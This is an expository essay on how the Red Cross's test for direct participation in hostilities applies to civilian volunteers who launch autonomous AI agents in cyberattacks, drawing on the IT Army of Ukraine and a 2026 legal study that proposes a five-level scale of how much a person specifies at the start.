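Civilians also take part in cyber conflict. After Russia's invasion in 2022, about 300,000 people subscribed within weeks to the channel of the IT Army of Ukraine, which gave volunteers Russian targets to attack. In war, an enemy may not attack civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and then only while they are doing so. Volunteers whose hacking counts as direct participation therefore risk being lawfully targeted and killed.

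The International Committee of the Red Cross published a three-part test in 2009. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against another. Harm is direct if it follows in "one causal step", or if the act is an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that causes it. Financing or making weapons doesn't count, even when the attack could not happen without them.

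Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, apply the test to three volunteers. The first uses AI to write an attack program and runs it personally. The second approves every step that an agent proposes. Both take a direct part in hostilities. The third gives a group of agents a goal, starts them and leaves, and the agents spend hours or days deciding what to attack and how. Saito and colleagues argue that too many steps separate this volunteer from the harm, and that there are no other people whose actions could complete a coordinated operation. The test would therefore treat the volunteer like someone who makes weapons, a result they consider contrary to the test's purpose. They knew of no documented case in the war in Ukraine.

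One objection is that people who lay mines also leave before the explosion, yet under the Red Cross guidance they take a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues reply that a mine carries out a decision its owner has already made, whereas the agents make new ones. The difference is real but may not protect the volunteer. Under the guidance, distance in time and space does not rule out direct causation, and a court could reasonably treat launching an attack on a chosen enemy as the decisive act.

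To measure the difference, Saito and colleagues propose recording how much the person specified at the start, on a five-level scale that runs from a full plan with target, method and steps to an objective alone. They think the test works at the first two levels, is debatable at the next two and fails at the fifth. They place their third volunteer at the fifth level, although in their example the volunteer has already chosen a particular military supplier's network. That looks closer to the fourth level, where they say the existing test can still work.

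The scale would also be useful in ordinary courts, because a log of the original instructions is better evidence of intent than a count of later approvals. Companies that host agents could keep such logs, but Saito and colleagues acknowledge that these companies would have no record of a volunteer who runs an agent at home.
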